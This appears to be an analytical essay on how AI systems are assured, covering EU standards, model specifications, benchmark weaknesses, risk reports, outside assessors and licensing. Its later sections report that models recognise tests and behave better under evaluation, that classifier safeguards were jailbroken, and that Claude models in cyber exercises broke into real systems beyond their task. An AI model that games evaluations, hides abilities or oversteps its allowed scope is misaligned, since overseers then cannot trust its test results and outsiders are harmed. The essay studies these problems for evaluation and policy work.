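EN 18286 is about Article 17, the only article that CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names. The October 2025 draft of the standard has clauses on monitoring in use and reporting serious incidents, which Article 17 lists as parts of a quality management system. Under the draft, providers are to choose other harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or technical solutions of their own for the requirements on the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15. A company can therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that its ranking software is accurate or its data are representative.

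Even for Article 17, it is not entirely certain that the presumption applies. The Act's general clause on the presumption refers to the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission cited Articles 9 to 15 when it explained the clause in its request for standards. Article 17 is in the next section. However, the Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17, and the 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers probably intended the presumption to cover Article 17.

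The draft is more helpful on how to check measures that protect fundamental rights, which test scores alone cannot do. It suggests consulting the people affected or their representatives, testing under real conditions, and asking independent experts from several fields to review the results. The provider of the ranking software could ask an organisation for older workers to look for harms that its engineers overlooked.

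The standards on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness do not yet give a presumption of conformity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that work on the standards had accelerated significantly. But EN 18286 was the first to reach the Official Journal, and CEN-CENELEC say later standards will support risk management, cybersecurity and logging. If the duties applied today, providers of biometric systems would have to use a notified body, because they could not meet the condition for choosing internal control.

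### A certificate for a company or for a product

Many companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor who issues one has checked that the company has assigned responsibilities for AI and follows its AI policies and procedures, but has not established that a particular product is accurate enough to sell.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for covering Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's. The ISO standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. Software that unfairly rejects a few older applicants might therefore be a small risk to its maker's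 business but a serious risk to those applicants.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value because a company can reuse the procedures that match EN 18286, and an annex to the draft shows which clauses of the two standards correspond. But a buyer who wants evidence about the software should ask for the test report. A notified body's certificate under Annex VII is closer to what most people expect from certification because it covers the documentation of one specific system as well as the provider's procedures.

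### Who decides what is "appropriate"

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't state one, and no single figure could suit software for ranking applicants, identifying faces and detecting strokes. The lack of a set level may make the requirement hard to fail, particularly if the provider also checks the result. However, the Act does require providers to set thresholds beforehand, justify their metrics and disclose the accuracy, so authorities and customers have something specific to challenge.

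Standards could narrow the provider's discretion. Under the Commission's review checklist, their requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and their tests must be reproducible. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found that the level of detail of the technical requirements was one of the main problems. A year later, it said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps but was not planning common specifications at that stage. Until there is a standard for accuracy, a provider's best defence is to derive its accuracy figure from the amount of harm that is tolerable, which was not done for SMIRK's 93%.

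Moving the decision into standards also gives it to the people who write them. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the standards bodies have to make discretionary choices about the appropriate level of protection for safety and rights.

### The dispute over openness

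The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wanted the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes made public. The group argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21.

The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wide sharing of the member lists and minutes, and that anyone interested could ask to take part through their national standards body. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission added that the public's right to read finished standards does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. It also said that anyone can comment on drafts during a public enquiry. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of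 JTC 21's experts, but acknowledged that it had no official statistics and that the member list does not show employers.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), in which she asks the Commission to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

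The Commission's legal point is reasonable, but experts have already made the important choices by the time a standard takes effect. Outsiders can object to a threshold during a public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't reveal who proposed it or why. If a future standard limits how many suitable applicants a ranking program may reject, reviewers will also need the reasons for that number.

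## General-purpose models, which have evidence but no certificate

A large language model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so it has no single intended use to test against. No authority certifies such models before release, but their developers publish a lot of evidence, which includes rough counterparts to most of the familiar kinds of assurance evidence.

| Evidence for an aircraft, car or medical device | Counterpart for a general-purpose model | Main weakness of the counterpart |
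|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Behaviour specification | Few measurable limits and no operating domain |
| Data records | Summary of the training content | No intended use to compare the data with |
| Tests derived from requirements | Capability and safety evaluations | Unclear what a score means for actual use |
| Proofs | None for the whole model | Verification tools handle only far smaller networks |
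| Process records | The company's own safety framework | The company can rewrite it |
| Operating records | Monitoring logs and incident reports | Unknown share of incidents missed |
| Certification file | System card and risk report | No authority has to accept it |

A system card describes one model at release, including its test results and safeguards. A risk report presents an argument about how dangerous a company's models are as a group, sometimes including unreleased ones.

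### Behaviour specifications

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents describe how a model should behave and what takes priority in a conflict. The Model Spec ranks instructions so that users cannot override certain rules set by OpenAI. Under the constitution, Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight over being helpful.

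Some of these rules, such as a ban on helping people build biological weapons, are easy to test, but others depend on judgement. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was honest enough, or whether its benefits outweighed its risks, so engineers cannot verify these rules as they would a formal requirement.

Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, checked 16 models against more than 100 statements from their developers' specifications, using the developers' own models as judges. Compliance fell short by up to 20%. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote scenarios in which two values conflict and found more than 70,000 in which 12 leading models differed substantially. Many of these scenarios exposed contradictions or gaps in the specifications, so the method can also be used to review requirements.

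### A missing ability or a working safeguard

Developers usually argue that a model is safe by claiming either that it lacks a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack on a power grid, or that it has the ability but safeguards stop people from using it. Lee and colleagues cite a published template for the first kind of claim, applied to cyberattacks.

To support a claim that a model cannot carry out an attack, testers have to choose tasks that anyone capable of the attack could do, and then try hard to make the model succeed. They should switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and perhaps train it further on similar tasks. Even then, failures support the claim only weakly, although a single success can refute it. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times will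 almost certainly succeed at least once.

The tasks also have to be hard enough to show the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the tests, trends, earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

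Surveys about how people use a model can also provide weak evidence that it lacks a capability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, drawing on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

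A claim that safeguards work needs evidence from people who try to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block dangerous questions and answers. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of 183 people found one method that got past a prototype on every test question. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that refused fewer harmless questions, and within a week four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge. The first result was true, but it did not carry over to a different version and a larger group of attackers.

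The safeguard must also be switched on wherever it is needed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed the gap, so developers also need records of which traffic passed through them.

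A claim that a model can't do something can fail as soon as the company trains a better model or somebody finds a better way to use the old one, and a claim about safeguards can fail when somebody shares a new way around them.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar interactive environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both results, which the test's organisers verified. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

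The right score to use as evidence depends on the claim. Only the standard setup allows a fair ranking of the two models, and Fable 5.2 is ahead there. The 70.3% would be misleading as evidence that Astra lacks an ability, because the adapted run shows that the model can do more. A company that wants to know how well Astra will work in its own product needs a third test, with the tools and instructions it will use. A score should therefore be reported with its full setup, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, just as a SMIRK result has to be reported with the version of the network.

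### When the questions are in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which METR uses to measure how long a task AI can complete, have public solutions. That is 64 tasks, but it is unclear how many of them are among the 97 that METR used in its benchmark. If all of them are, two thirds of the benchmark's tasks have public solutions. A public solution does not prove that a model memorised it, but it is a reason to ask for separate scores on tasks with and without public solutions.

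OpenAI gave stronger evidence in February 2026, when it explained why it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of how well models fix software bugs. For some tasks, the leading models it examined could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem's wording.

Developers can keep tests private or write new ones after training ends. Both methods make it harder for outsiders to check the questions.

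### When the score measures something else

Even a clean test may not measure what its name suggests. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Passing those tests is evidence that a change fixes a specific fault, but only weak evidence that a maintainer would accept it.

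*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a review of 445 language model benchmarks by a team of 29 experts. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Many were also described as measuring a broad quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition of it. SMIRK's accuracy requirement was similarly unclear, with three plausible readings, but its testers could still count missed pedestrians, and these broad qualities have no such direct count. Testers can strengthen the link between a score and the quality it is meant to measure by comparing scores with results from real work, as METR did with the maintainers.

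### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an emergency brake, a language model can often tell a test from real use, and it may behave better during the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 conversations from tests and from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

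According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal verdict on the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main reservation was that test recognition might have weakened the alignment results, which were part of the supporting evidence.

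Tests can provide much less evidence of alignment if a misaligned model recognises them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor gives a new model a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and a well-aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the assessor's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If a misaligned model recognises most of the tests and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

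Models can also treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so misconfiguration does not explain what followed. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on that rate is about 11%, so the behaviour was not rare in this test. The rate is not an estimate for ordinary customers, because the testers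 had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic's search for further incidents also shows how hard operating records are to interpret. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, staff found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But finding four out of four supports only an upper bound of 53% on the share of incidents that the search misses. Anthropic could get a much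 better estimate by planting a few dozen artificial incidents and counting how many the search finds.

### How confidence is lost between test and field

Test results carry over even less well when a model works as an agent, using tools and a memory to carry out a task over many steps. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system under test on which these practices rely. All eight hold less well for agents, so even accurate test results no longer reliably show how the system will behave in the field.

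Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, in which several agents work with people. Each level adds something that tests of the level below could not cover.

**Errors build up over many steps.** If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 independent steps without an error only 37% of the time. A real agent may correct a mistake or build on it, so testers have to judge the whole sequence of actions instead of single answers.

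**An agent chooses some of its own inputs.** It decides which sources to read and which tools to use, so testers cannot list its inputs in advance as they could for SMIRK. The agent may also add more agents after the test.

An agent that remembers last week's work is no longer quite the system the testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. A developer who repeats tests only after a software release would miss the change.

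Two agents may produce plans that are each sensible but incompatible with each other. Delegation between agents also speeds up the work, which leaves a human supervisor less time to notice a failure.

Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about such systems lack support, but that developers may be able to support narrower ones as methods mature. For an agent that orders spare parts, a developer might claim that it can spend no more than a fixed amount because a separate program blocks larger orders. Supporting that claim requires testing the blocking program, not everything the agent might try to do. Other claims could be limited to certain missions or specify how much results vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have an expiry date and want somebody to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems right for any agent with a memory, including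 those outside the military.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers (those with the most capable models) have begun to combine their evidence into arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

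The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and covers unreleased models too. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, which in simplified form are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has discovered, is very unlikely.
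4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are somewhat likely to do so for the kind in claim 3.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the alignment tests. Each argument alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they do not share a weakness. But if a model can hide misalignment in this year's tests, earlier models may have hidden it in last year's, and their good record would then add little. The report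 lists among its limitations that the model recognises tests more often and has stronger hidden abilities.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, ran no tests, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented.

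METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. It relied mainly on an argument from inability, that the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Anthropic's own case also relies on safeguards and good alignment.

They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

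These two judgements are compatible. METR can accept that the risk is low today because current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and still find the evidence about alignment and monitoring too weak for more capable models. However, the argument from limited capability, which convinced METR, will be the first to stop holding. In June, METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic's report already covers a stronger successor, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. If the next models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment and monitoring than METR found in this report.

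A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had a similar result. The reviewers agree that the risk from the July models was low, but think it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Until recently, outside assessors worked mostly with what a company chose to send them. Anthropic and OpenAI both widened their access in autumn 2026.

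| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of the risk report | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither of which Anthropic used |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| METR's November assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Redaction of any non-public information, which METR may disclose |
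| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot block their conclusions. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

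Giving assessors more access does not guarantee that the public sees more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, much as patients rely on the FDA's reading of a confidential file, except that METR cannot refuse approval as the FDA can.

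Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

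Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a release, but that does not make its work worthless as evidence. METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. Gyges's objection is strongest where METR's conclusions are reassuring and the evidence behind them is redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could verify. It is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. If the methods are this unsettled, the evidence has to be open to other researchers, because an expert's verdict on secret material cannot help them develop better methods.

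### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also run evaluations that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

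A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. They also agree to independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

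The Commission does not approve models before release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. They must state in the release report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. New York's RAISE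 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports.

A duty to follow one's own framework is only as strict as the framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote a weaker compliance framework alongside its main safety policy, with no binding rules on internal use. The critic also says the company dropped its earlier promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when methods are this immature, but a certifier would not let an applicant rewrite the objectives mid-project.

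### Would a licence or a certificate help?

Supporters of licensing want an authority to decide on a dangerous model before it is in use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licences for developing or releasing the most capable models, since companies may discover dangerous abilities late and cannot easily undo a release. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument by showing that models can harm outsiders, but the harm happened during tests, so a licence required only for release would have come too late.

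Narayanan and Kapoor's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) objects that licensing would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and would concentrate power in a few companies. Cotra's point about immature methods also means that an authority that certified a model as safe today would have no accepted test to base the decision on. Customers might then trust the certificate more than the evidence justifies.

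This last objection is convincing against a certificate but less so against a licence. Certifying a model means confirming that it meets a standard, and no adequate standard exists yet for catastrophic risks. A licence is permission with conditions, and an authority can set useful conditions even if it cannot prove that a model is safe. It could require secure test environments, access for assessors whom the company cannot dismiss, prompt incident reports and a halt when agreed warning signs appear, all of which inspectors can check now. Narrower certificates are also possible for products built on general-purpose models, such as a program that summarises patients' records, because these products have an intended use, a group of users and countable errors.
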